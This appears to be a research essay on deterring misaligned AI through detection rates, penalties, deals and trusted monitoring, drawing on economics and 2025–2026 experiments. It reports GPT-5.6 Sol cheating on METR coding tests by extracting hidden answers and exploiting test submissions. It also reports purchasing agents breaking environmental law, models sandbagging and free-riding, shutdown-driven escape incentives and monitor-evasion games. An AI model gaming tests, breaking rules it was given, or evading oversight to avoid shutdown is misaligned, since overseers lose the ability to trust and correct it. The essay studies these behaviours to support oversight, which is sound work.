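
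Redwood Research thinks that an early misaligned model should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article about future systems that can pursue long-term plans at roughly human level, argues that companies will want to turn off or reprogram even partly misaligned models. In its example, a model whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. If a model expects to be turned off or reprogrammed anyway, the threat of further legal sanctions does little to deter it.

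Expecting shutdown also raises g, because if honest work ends in shutdown, a successful escape is worth everything the model could do afterwards. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The game has only two players, "humans" and "AIs", which is a drastic simplification. Salib and Goldstein restrict the argument to AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which would take a real risk in a conflict. This excludes the language models of early 2026, which they thought people could simply turn off.

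A model that expects to be replaced can still behave well for a while. Suppose it foresees an opportunity worth 50 three tasks from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, and allowing for the risk of detection at that point, this adds about 35 to what the model would lose if it were removed today. At a p of 0.2, the engineers now deter gains of almost 9 instead of 1.8. The model works honestly so that it will still be in place for the bigger opportunity, much as the inspected party in von Stengel's game waits for the inspections to run out.

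A model's incentives also depend on what happens after its removal. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that unemployment benefits weaken the threat of dismissal, so firms have to pay more to prevent shirking. Likewise, a company that promised to keep every retired model running would lower L for any model that valued this. If the company kept only models with clean records, it would raise L, and the threat would still work on a model's last task. It might even deter cheating that would come to light only years later, if the model was patient enough to care.

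### How motives and options combine

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in ways people didn't intend, with its best alternative. The comparison depends on four things: how satisfied the AI would be with the alternative, how much it wants what it would get by succeeding (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way (inhibition), and how much it dislikes trying and failing (failure aversion).

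His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal 10 million dollars, with about a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name. He gives no figures for how much she values these outcomes, so suppose that a successful theft is worth 10 to her, failure is worth −5 and her present life is worth 6. Then g is 4, L is 11, and at even odds she is better off not attempting the theft. If she hates her job and her present life is worth only 1, g rises to 9, L falls to 6, and she is better off attempting it.

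Suppose she also dislikes lying and stealing, enough to take 2 off the value of the theft whether it succeeds or fails. That makes g 7 and L 8, so she stays honest. She would still have stolen if success had been certain, or if she had had no scruples. Carlsmith thinks work on alignment has concentrated too much on the extremes, where an AI is either safe whatever its options or safe whatever its motives. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to be useful for AI.

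A better job raises L for this employee and also lowers g, because she would have to give up the job even if the theft succeeded. The software company's bonus for work that passes inspection raised only L.

An AI must also plan ahead and care about consequences far enough in the future before seizing power makes sense to it. A model that cares only about a coding task due in ten minutes may not have time to steal computing power and use it. But that model also doesn't care what the company could do to it after those ten minutes, so although a short horizon makes seizing power less attractive, it also makes minor cheating harder to deter.

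If an AI is powerful enough to take over easily and in many different ways, the only parts of this framework that still matter are its ambition and its satisfaction with the alternative to takeover. Failure is too unlikely to affect its choice, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Carlsmith finds this scenario disturbingly plausible if AI advances very fast, but not inevitable, because somewhat weaker AIs would already exist and could help guard the stronger one. That helps only if the AIs don't work together against their overseers.

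To get useful work as well as safety, overseers need to make doing the task properly better for the model than any other option, including slacking. A bonus may do more here than a penalty. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine owner who can't see how hard an employee works. The employee's find is worth either 2,000 dollars or 500, and hard work raises the chance of the better find from one third to two thirds. An employee on a fixed wage slacks, so even with the wage at its minimum of zero, the owner expects to make only 1,000 dollars. A bonus of 100 dollars for the better find gets the employee to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about 1,433.

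Working hard raises the employee's expected bonus by about 33 dollars, so the bonus is enough if the employee would accept less than that for the effort. The owner needs to see only the gold. For code, the company would need a similar measure of results that honest effort reliably improves, and a reward that the model wants.

### Does economics predict modest losses?

The owner and the employee have a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests and information differ from its own. Economists have studied such problems for decades, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks their findings are reassuring. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, responds to a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, some come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control.

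Agents can earn a rent, which is pay beyond what it would take to hire them if the principal could see everything they knew and did. One example is the surplus of 5 that the employer in Khouzani and colleagues' model must offer a worker it can seldom audit. Hanson expects such rents, and the other losses from imperfect agents, to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI made people twice as productive, they would lose about twice as much to their agents and still gain overall. He notes that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely smart, yet the losses in these models are modest. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with cleverer advisers.

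His critics reply that perfect rationality in principal-agent models doesn't give the agent an advantage over the principal, who is usually just as rational and knows every action the agent could take. The boss in the outsourcing model knows that contractors may guess. But a company whose AI is better at computer security than its engineers may not know which attacks are possible, and no contract can set a penalty for an attack nobody has thought of. Principal-agent models also tend to assume that courts will enforce the contract, and the young monarch may do well with clever advisers as long as someone can make them keep their agreements.

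Another reply is that a rent measures what agents get from the job, not what they do with it later. In Christiano's scenario, ordinary rents could have funded the worst harm, which comes late, for instance when an automated corporation absconds with the money.

A commenter on Hanson's post calls replies of this kind "generic excuses", since no literature can cover every combination of assumptions. That is partly fair, because a gap in the models isn't evidence of catastrophe. But Hanson's own list of what makes agents harder to manage includes hidden actions, noisy information about results and easy coordination between agents, and all of these could be worse with AI. His argument is most convincing for routine work, where the engineers know what the model could do and can take away more than it could gain. It is much less convincing for a single act that they haven't imagined.

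### Paying a misaligned model to cooperate

If a model has little to lose, its overseers could give it something to lose. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each side values what it receives more than what it gives up, so both end up better off. An AI that expects many such trades has future gains to lose, like Shapiro and Stiglitz's well-paid worker.

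Salib and Goldstein don't think that humans and AIs could just sign a peace treaty, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it. They are also sceptical of rights that protect only an AI's wellbeing, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. Those rights benefit the AI but leave humans worse off, and humans can't guarantee that they will keep honouring them as AIs become more capable. Trade is different because humans benefit too, which gives them a reason to continue. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could last even if AIs surpassed humans at every task, because an AI's time might become too valuable to spend on some of them.

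But trade restrains an AI only if the AI expects to keep trading for long enough. A model due to be replaced next month can make few trades before then, and a right to own property helps only if the model wants something that its property can buy after it is replaced.

Redwood Research proposes deals with models that may be in this position. It calls a misaligned model "early" if the model has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, directly or through a successor. People might pay such a model to stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes, or demonstrate that it is misaligned. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, and a third party would hold most of the money in escrow until people could judge whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

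Delaying the reward also strengthens the checks. Suppose today's engineers would catch a certain act of sabotage with probability 0.2, but later tools would expose it with probability 0.8. If the model values the money in escrow at 5 and doesn't mind waiting, the risk of losing it deters sabotage that would gain the model up to 4, instead of up to 1. A model that cared only about this week would ignore that risk.

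Such a deal needn't be enormous. If complete control of the future were worth 100 to the model, a 1% chance of it would be worth 1. An offer worth 5 that the model thinks people will honour with probability 0.3 is worth 1.5, so it should accept the offer over that chance. If it puts the probability at 0.1, the offer is worth only 0.5 and it should refuse. The developer could raise the offer to 20, but Redwood Research warns that implausibly generous offers may be less believable. If the probability fell to 0.04, the larger offer would be worth 0.8 and the model should still refuse.

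### Would the model believe the promise?

Shapiro and Stiglitz found the same problem with human workers. A worker could deposit a bond and lose it for shirking, so the firm wouldn't need to pay high wages. But the firm could then falsely accuse honest workers of shirking and keep their bonds, and outsiders couldn't easily tell who was right. Promising higher pay later has the same weakness, because the firm can fire people just before the raise is due. A firm's concern for its reputation helps, but job applicants often don't know how it treated earlier workers.

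A model is less able than a job applicant to judge whether an offer is genuine. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* calls this "a very vulnerable epistemic position", because people have so much control over what the model experiences. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that people routinely lie to models when testing them, so a model that receives an offer might reasonably suspect another test. Developers could publish a policy stating when they intend to be honest with models. Later models might then read about the policy in their training data or online, but it would help only if they believed the company intended to follow it.

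The foundation partly addresses this problem, since the model would have to place more trust in the foundation's trustees than in the developer. Developers can also build a track record by promptly paying for help that they can verify immediately. Some researchers train models on invented facts for experiments, which undermines these efforts by giving models a reason to doubt what they have read.

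People also have reasons for doubt. A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* commented that a model might admit to being misaligned but be unable to give convincing evidence, which would make the admission much less valuable. The post acknowledges that a model might accept a deal even though it had never sabotaged anything, or fail to keep a deal in other conversations because it didn't believe it had made one. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* divides the obstacles into three types, none of which rules out every deal, and advises against focusing only on human credibility.

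Developers also need to know what to offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the question of what an AI "wants". A company that can't answer this for its own model doesn't know whether a payment increases L. The company could ask the model, but a misaligned model has reasons to misstate what it would accept. The company could also vary the rewards and penalties and watch whether the model's behaviour changes.

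## Do today's models respond to rewards and detection?

The deterrence condition is useful only if a model's behaviour changes with p, g and L. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested this by promising models money, stating penalties for mistakes and telling them how likely an audit was. Their results bear on two views of language models. A model may be a calculating agent that picks whichever option best serves its aims, in which case overseers can steer it by changing what the options are worth. Or it may be a set of trained habits, responding to an incentive only where training made it do so.

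If a model calculates which action is best for it, its behaviour should change when the odds or the stakes change, but not when they are only reworded. A model that acts out of habit might ignore a hundredfold increase in a penalty, then behave completely differently after one line is added to the prompt.

### Tips and threats

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful overall effect on their accuracy, though some users believe it helps. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, on 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, with 25 trials per question for each prompt. Some prompts promised a thousand or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. One threatened to punch the model, and another contained an email warning that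 the model would have to be shut down and replaced if it failed any of 100 trials. On single questions, changing the prompt could raise accuracy by 36 percentage points or lower it by 35, but nobody could predict which questions would benefit. The email lowered the scores of two Gemini models because they discussed it instead of answering.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 23 models and eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Models that expected 50 cents per correct answer got 68.6% right, and models that expected no pay got 68.1%.

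We can learn little about deterrence from these results. Nobody paid the models, which had no way to spend the money and perhaps no reason to believe the promise. Belotti and colleagues also argue that a model always makes as much "effort" as its architecture allows, so a reward has nothing to increase. That goes too far, since many models can vary how long they reason before answering, and a model can sandbag. But nothing in these tasks gave a model a reason to hold back, so a reward couldn't do much to increase its effort.

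### Penalties for wrong answers

Guessing is a better test, because a model that guesses takes a risk. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. In the earlier formula, g is then 1 and L is λ, so guessing raises the expected score only if p, the chance that the answer is wrong, is below 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If λ is 100, it should say "I don't know" unless it is about 99% sure.

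Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, explained a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers to 11 leading models and asked them to maximise their expected score on school mathematics, medical and science questions. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the models typically still declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Under the higher penalties, they would have scored better by never answering.

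*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compared models' choices with their stated confidence and found that, on hard questions, they kept answering under high penalties even when that confidence was low enough to make declining the better choice. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why models fail to decline, although a model that is wrongly sure of every answer would have no reason to decline, whatever the penalty.

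In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) ran his main tests on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model did not have to judge its own accuracy. Moon told it the probability that a given answer was correct, stated the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037.

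The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence the rule required from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. An overseer who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were weighing the risk. Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon cites an earlier study in which four leading models declined more as the required confidence rose, though at the two higher levels they still did no better than a policy of never answering.

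GPT-5 mini responded to a larger reward for abstaining but hardly at all to a larger penalty for wrong answers. In *I-CALM* (2026), researchers told the model that a correct answer would earn 1, a wrong one would lose 1 and abstaining would earn 0.4. About 42% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 left that share almost unchanged, although the model should then have answered only when more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut the share to 28.5%. But an agent maximizing its reward would then have abstained every time, because a correct answer still earned only 1, and GPT-5 mini still answered some of the questions.

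Models are much better at choosing the option with the highest expected payoff when the prompt states the payoff of each option. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models choose how to report the factors behind an answer. Suppressing the factors had the higher expected payoff under one audit rule, and reporting them truthfully had the higher payoff under another. When the models were given the expected payoffs, they nearly always chose the best option, honest or not. When they were given only a description of the audit rule, they reported truthfully far less often under the rule that favored it. Picking the largest number from a list takes little calculation, though, and a model might do it simply because it takes that to be the task.

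### Fines and audits at work

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), the most direct test of deterrence so far, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and buy office supplies, with instructions to keep costs down and deliveries quick. For purchases over 1,000 dollars, state law favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one 2,800, so breaking the rule saved 2,400 dollars. The certified suppliers were also slower.

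The prompt either mentioned no fine or described one of three: $2,400 with an unlikely audit, $4,800 with a possible one, or $7,200 with a likely one. Under Becker's condition, a fine deters if the probability of an audit times the fine is at least the gain. The smallest fine therefore deters only if an audit is certain, the middle one if the probability is at least 0.5, and the largest if it is at least one third.

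Okamoto and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts. In some they wrote that the law required certified suppliers, in others only that an environmental law covered such purchases, and in others that compliance was optional. The table gives the percentage of purchases from certified suppliers for six of the models.

| Model | Required, no fine | Required, small fine | Law noted, no fine | Law noted, small fine |
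|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 or more |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

Mentioning a small fine often made models less likely to obey the law. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where a fine for collecting children late led to more late collections because parents treated it as a price. Ordinary deterrence theory might explain the effect in models, though the researchers conclude that it can't. If a prompt mentions no fine, a calculating agent could reasonably expect that breaking the law would cost a company more than 2,400 dollars. Learning that the fine is small and an audit unlikely would then lower its estimate of the risk. Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour fit this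 explanation when the law required certified suppliers, as its compliance fell from 100% to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the largest.

The same model complied only 18% of the time under the largest fine when the prompt called compliance optional. The fine and the likely audit were the same in both cases, so calculation alone doesn't explain the difference. When the prompt reported that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%. Calculation doesn't easily explain this either, because a fine that only cancels the saving wouldn't make compliance more profitable than violation, even if an audit were certain. The model may have assumed other harms, such as damage to the company's reputation, or it may have followed a cue in the prompt.

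A deadline had the strongest effect. With a small fine and a prompt that only noted the law, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when the employee said the purchase was urgent. The models could partly have been weighing the tradeoff, because a deadline makes the slower supplier more costly. But for most models the problem persisted even when the prompt told them to obey all laws whatever the user asked, and only Qwen's compliance recovered fully.

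Each combination of model and prompt had at most 25 trials, which leaves a margin of about 10 points either way, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate. A more basic limit is that the company, not the model, would pay the fine, so the experiment shows whether a model weighs penalties on its employer's behalf, not whether a loss of its own would deter it. The models also weren't hiding their violations, since they mentioned the rule they were breaking in 96% of more than 6,000 cases.

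Newer models may be harder to tempt. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), GPT-6 and Opus models made accounting judgements under four kinds of pressure, including an inducement. Their judgements either stayed the same or became more cautious. Classic studies of people found the opposite for three of the four pressures, though they used different tasks. Resistance to inducements is useful in an auditor, but it may also mean that a bonus can't motivate the model.

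### When models can punish each other

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the total paid in was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. With all seven in one group, a player got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it paid in, so keeping all 20 left it about 15 tokens better off than paying them all in.

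Before each round, the players chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, they received 20 more tokens and could spend one to take three from another player or to give another player one. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18, enough to make free-riding a losing choice. Yet all the models tested preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded.

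Four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, never free-rode: they always contributed more than 5 tokens. Llama contributed 18.7 on average, slightly more than the human players. Three of the four almost never punished anyone, so actual punishment can't have kept them contributing, though the possibility of it might have.

Models trained to reason at length before answering were less cooperative. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. In one explanation, it gave the reason that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, so the best strategy was to contribute nothing, which is how a calculating agent should behave where p is zero. This behavior also reduced the group's earnings, to about 40 tokens per player per round, compared with 47 for Llama. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, always joined the group with sanctions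 at its medium setting, never free-rode, and contributed about 11 tokens each round, largely regardless of what happened.

These results come from early 2025 models, most of which played the game five times and two only once. Llama and o1-mini behaved largely the same under different rules and wording, which is reassuring. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found less stable behaviour when models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in different languages. Switching from English to Vietnamese often reversed what they did. The payoffs don't depend on the language of the instructions, so the models seem to have acted more from habit than from calculation.

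### Penalties inside training

A model may or may not use information about a penalty in its prompt, but a penalty in training changes the model itself. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as "incentivized" toward a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Under this definition, the equations of deterrence can describe how training affects a model even if the model never weighs rewards against penalties.

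Mohamadi and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they also tried their penalties in training. A small model trained on logic puzzles without a penalty for mistakes almost never said "I don't know" and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Trained with a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline everything. This suggests that the large models that had ignored a stated penalty of 100 were capable of caution but had learned from training that any answer was better than none.

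They also trained a single model on several penalties, stating in each prompt which one applied. It became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did less well than models trained for one penalty each. Moon found something similar when he trained a model to follow stated confidence thresholds. The model didn't follow new thresholds consistently. Training on four thresholds instead of two helped, but the model still failed the test he had set in advance. Training can apparently teach a model to respond to a stated incentive, but so far only roughly.

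Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) added audits to training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Their models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and learned from a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. The scores were flawed, so a model could raise its score without improving its answers. In a random fraction of cases, an audit replaced the score with a better judge's and fined the model if the original score was much higher. They compared a 2% chance of an audit and a fine rate of 50 with a 20% chance and a rate of 5. The chance multiplied by the rate is 1 in both settings, so Becker's theory predicts the same deterrence for a risk-neutral offender.

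Frequent audits with mild fines worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Other models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 71.4% of the time with frequent audits, 67.2% with rare audits and 66.6% with none. By this measure, the rare, severe fines achieved almost nothing. Becker had reported that the certainty of punishment usually deters people more than its severity, but the cause here seems to be different. Wang and colleagues think that a rare, enormous fine disrupts training because a few fined answers dominate each adjustment of the model. The result isn't evidence about a model's attitude to risk, and it comes from one combination of small models, trained three times under each condition.

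Some audits in the experiment targeted suspicious answers, meaning those that one reward model scored much higher than another did. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, as some taxpayers report incomes just below a limit. The difference from random audits was small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, training can teach a model to avoid an audit without the model working out where the threshold is.

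### Learning whatever pays

The same experiment shows how cheating can develop from a flawed score. It used two reward models that couldn't check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the other to displays of diligence. Wang and colleagues then asked the trained models about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, towns and companies. Models trained with the first reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Models trained with the second invented details in only 17% and 30%, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

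The models applied what they had learned to questions about nonexistent things, which were rare in the training data. But their tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed, and neither scorer gave extra reward for agreeing. In these small models, learned misconduct spread to similar cases without becoming a general disposition to cheat. Larger models that have learned to exploit a score may generalise further, and an experiment on models of this size can't rule that out.

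OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how strongly a leading model can respond to a score. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

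The model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, as METR normally counts it, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A few long tasks can change the estimate a great deal, so the gap between the first two figures doesn't show how often the model cheated.

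A high score on this test brought the model no money and, since METR was testing a finished model, no further training reward. If the model was pursuing the score anyway, that was most likely because training had rewarded passing tests. Promises of money, which had probably never been kept during training, had no effect in the experiments with tips. But the exploits also required planning, because a model has to work out how the scoring operates before it can use an intermediate submission to reveal hidden tests. The goal may come from a habit formed in training, while the model works out how to reach it.

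METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so the rate of cheating in ordinary work could be higher or lower than in METR's tests. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

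### Calculation or habit?

Neither habit nor calculation accounts for all of these results, but habit accounts for more of them. It explains why some models ignore a hundredfold penalty but respond to a single line about abstaining, and why penalties work in training but barely work in a prompt. Calculation appears when someone lays out the payoffs, when a reasoning model plays a game with explicit rules, or when a model pursues a goal that training has given it, such as a high score. These conditions may become more common as developers train models on longer tasks with measurable results. But training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will calculate. In Mohamadi and colleagues' tests, models trained to reason were no more responsive to stated penalties than the others.

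None of these experiments involved a model that clearly had a lasting aim of its own and stood to lose something it valued, so they don't test deterrence in the case that matters most for AI control, a capable model that is hiding its aims. Such a model might be very good at weighing risks against rewards, but it might also ignore a stated penalty in a test if responding would reveal what it cared about.

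The software company would have to act differently depending on whether its model calculates or acts from habit. If the model calculates, the company can credibly announce that it reviews 21% of files and expect the model's behaviour to change. If the model acts from habit, the announcement may do nothing, or may even make things worse, as the small fine did for the purchasing assistants. The model's behaviour then depends on how often the checks caught cheating during training, and on what kinds of work. The company could raise that rate for sloppy code, which comes up thousands of times, but not for an act of sabotage that never came up in training.

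## Can a weaker checker deter a stronger worker?

The software company's engineers can't read everything the coding model writes, so they might use trusted monitoring. The checker is then usually weaker than the worker, and it can deter cheating only if it recognises a good share of the faults the worker has tried to disguise as harmless.

### When judging is easier than producing

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Most computer scientists believe many important problems are like this, though nobody has proved it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in human memory: people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it.

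Judging work can also be harder than producing it. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a task with one correct answer favours the judge, but a task with many may favour the producer, who needs to find only one. An engineer writing a secure login page can pick a simple design that she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever design she picked. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes the same point about programs that analyse sentences, which can't choose their input even though it determines how hard their job is. A misaligned worker could take advantage of this by writing a program that does the job but is hard to check.

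A question can have many correct answers and still be easy to judge if a simple rule separates right from wrong. There are infinitely many odd numbers, but a judge can recognise any of them by its last digit. It is also easy to check whether a program gives the right total for a certain invoice. It is much harder to check whether any input would make the program leak customer data, because although one such input would prove a fault, failing to find one proves little.

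Deliberate slacking is often even harder to judge. A checker can easily confirm that a delivery route visits every address, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take about as much work as the worker did.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models graded the steps of their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, they graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because approving every step without looking would have made the two shares equal. The mistakes were also honest ones that nobody had tried to hide.

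### From flags to detection

A checker can miss dishonest work or flag honest work, and people have time to review only some of what it flags, so all three affect p.

Say the coding model takes 10,000 actions in a week, such as editing a file or running a command, and 10 of them are dishonest. The trusted model flags 80% of the dishonest actions and 1% of the honest ones, which makes 8 correct flags and about 100 false alarms, or about 108 flags. If the engineers review every flag and always recognise dishonesty, p is 0.8. Under the deterrence condition, the checks then deter gains of up to L × p/(1 − p), which here is 4L.

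If the engineers have time for only 50 reviews and pick the flags at random, each flag has a 46% chance of a review, so p falls to 0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.37. The checks then deter dishonest work only when the gain from it is below about 0.59 of L. That limit is about a seventh of what it was, even though the checker is as good as before.

In general, let h be the hit rate (the share of dishonest actions that the checker flags), a the false-alarm rate, N the number of actions, d the number of dishonest ones and R the number of reviews. The number of flags is

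F = hd + a(N − d),

and if R is smaller than F, then

p = hR/F.

The table shows how p changes in the example.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Actions | Reviews | Flags | p | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10,000 | All flags | 108 | 0.80 | 4 L |
| 80% | 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 108 | 0.37 | 0.59 L |
| 100% | 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.83 L |
| 80% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 | 58 | 0.69 | 2.2 L |
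| 95% | 5% | 10,000 | 50 | 509 | 0.09 | 0.10 L |
| 80% | 1% | 20,000 | 50 | 216 | 0.19 | 0.23 L |

With only 50 reviews, halving the checker's false alarms would help more than making it catch every dishonest action. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so halving them almost doubles the chance that an engineer looks at any given flag. A more sensitive setting, which catches 95% of the dishonest actions but also flags 5% of the honest ones, would make deterrence much weaker. But even a mediocre checker is far better than none, because p would be only 0.005 if the engineers spent their 50 reviews on actions chosen at random from all 10,000.

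The engineers could do better by reviewing the most suspicious flags first, if the checker's scores are informative and the worker can't predict them. They could also skip the reviews and penalise every flagged action. They would then penalise 1% of honest actions and 80% of dishonest ones, which would deter dishonest actions with a gain of up to about 3.95 times the penalty. But about 100 of the 108 penalties would fall on honest work. In training, that would teach the model to avoid whatever the checker tends to flag, including some good ways of writing code.

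The hit rate also puts a ceiling on what extra checking can do. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyse an inspection game in which an inspection exposes a violation only with probability λ. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects with probability

g/(λ(g + L)),

which is the threshold for perfect inspections divided by the hit rate. If the gain equals the loss and λ is 0.8, the inspector inspects 62.5% of the time. If λ falls to 0.6, that rises to 83%, and the rate of violations goes up by a third as well. Below 0.5, violations would pay even if the inspector inspected every time.

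### Games between strong and weak models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four games to measure how well weaker overseers perform against stronger models that try to beat them. In the first, a model hides a fault in a short program and an overseer inspects the code. In the second, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the company's monitor. The third is the party game Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In the fourth, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner.

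The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role in each game, and compared these ratings with one for its general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden faults and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates. The estimates also assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which each model, once overseen, helps to oversee a slightly stronger one.

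If p is 0.1, checks deter only gains below about 0.11 of L. The true p for hidden faults might be even lower, because the overseer also won whenever the fault didn't work. But the 10% figure is projected from fitted lines. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers did little better than 50% against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers were better at producing working faults but did not hide them any better.

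These adversarial tests were fairly gentle. The models played the attacker because a prompt told them to, and many of the faults would have been obvious to a person, whereas real attacks can be spread across several files.

### Does an argument help the judge?

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to compensate for a weak judge. If one model defends a false claim, another equally capable model has an incentive to expose it.

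Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. That is still not much better than guessing, though the researchers had made the task hard by arranging for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. When judges instead questioned a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

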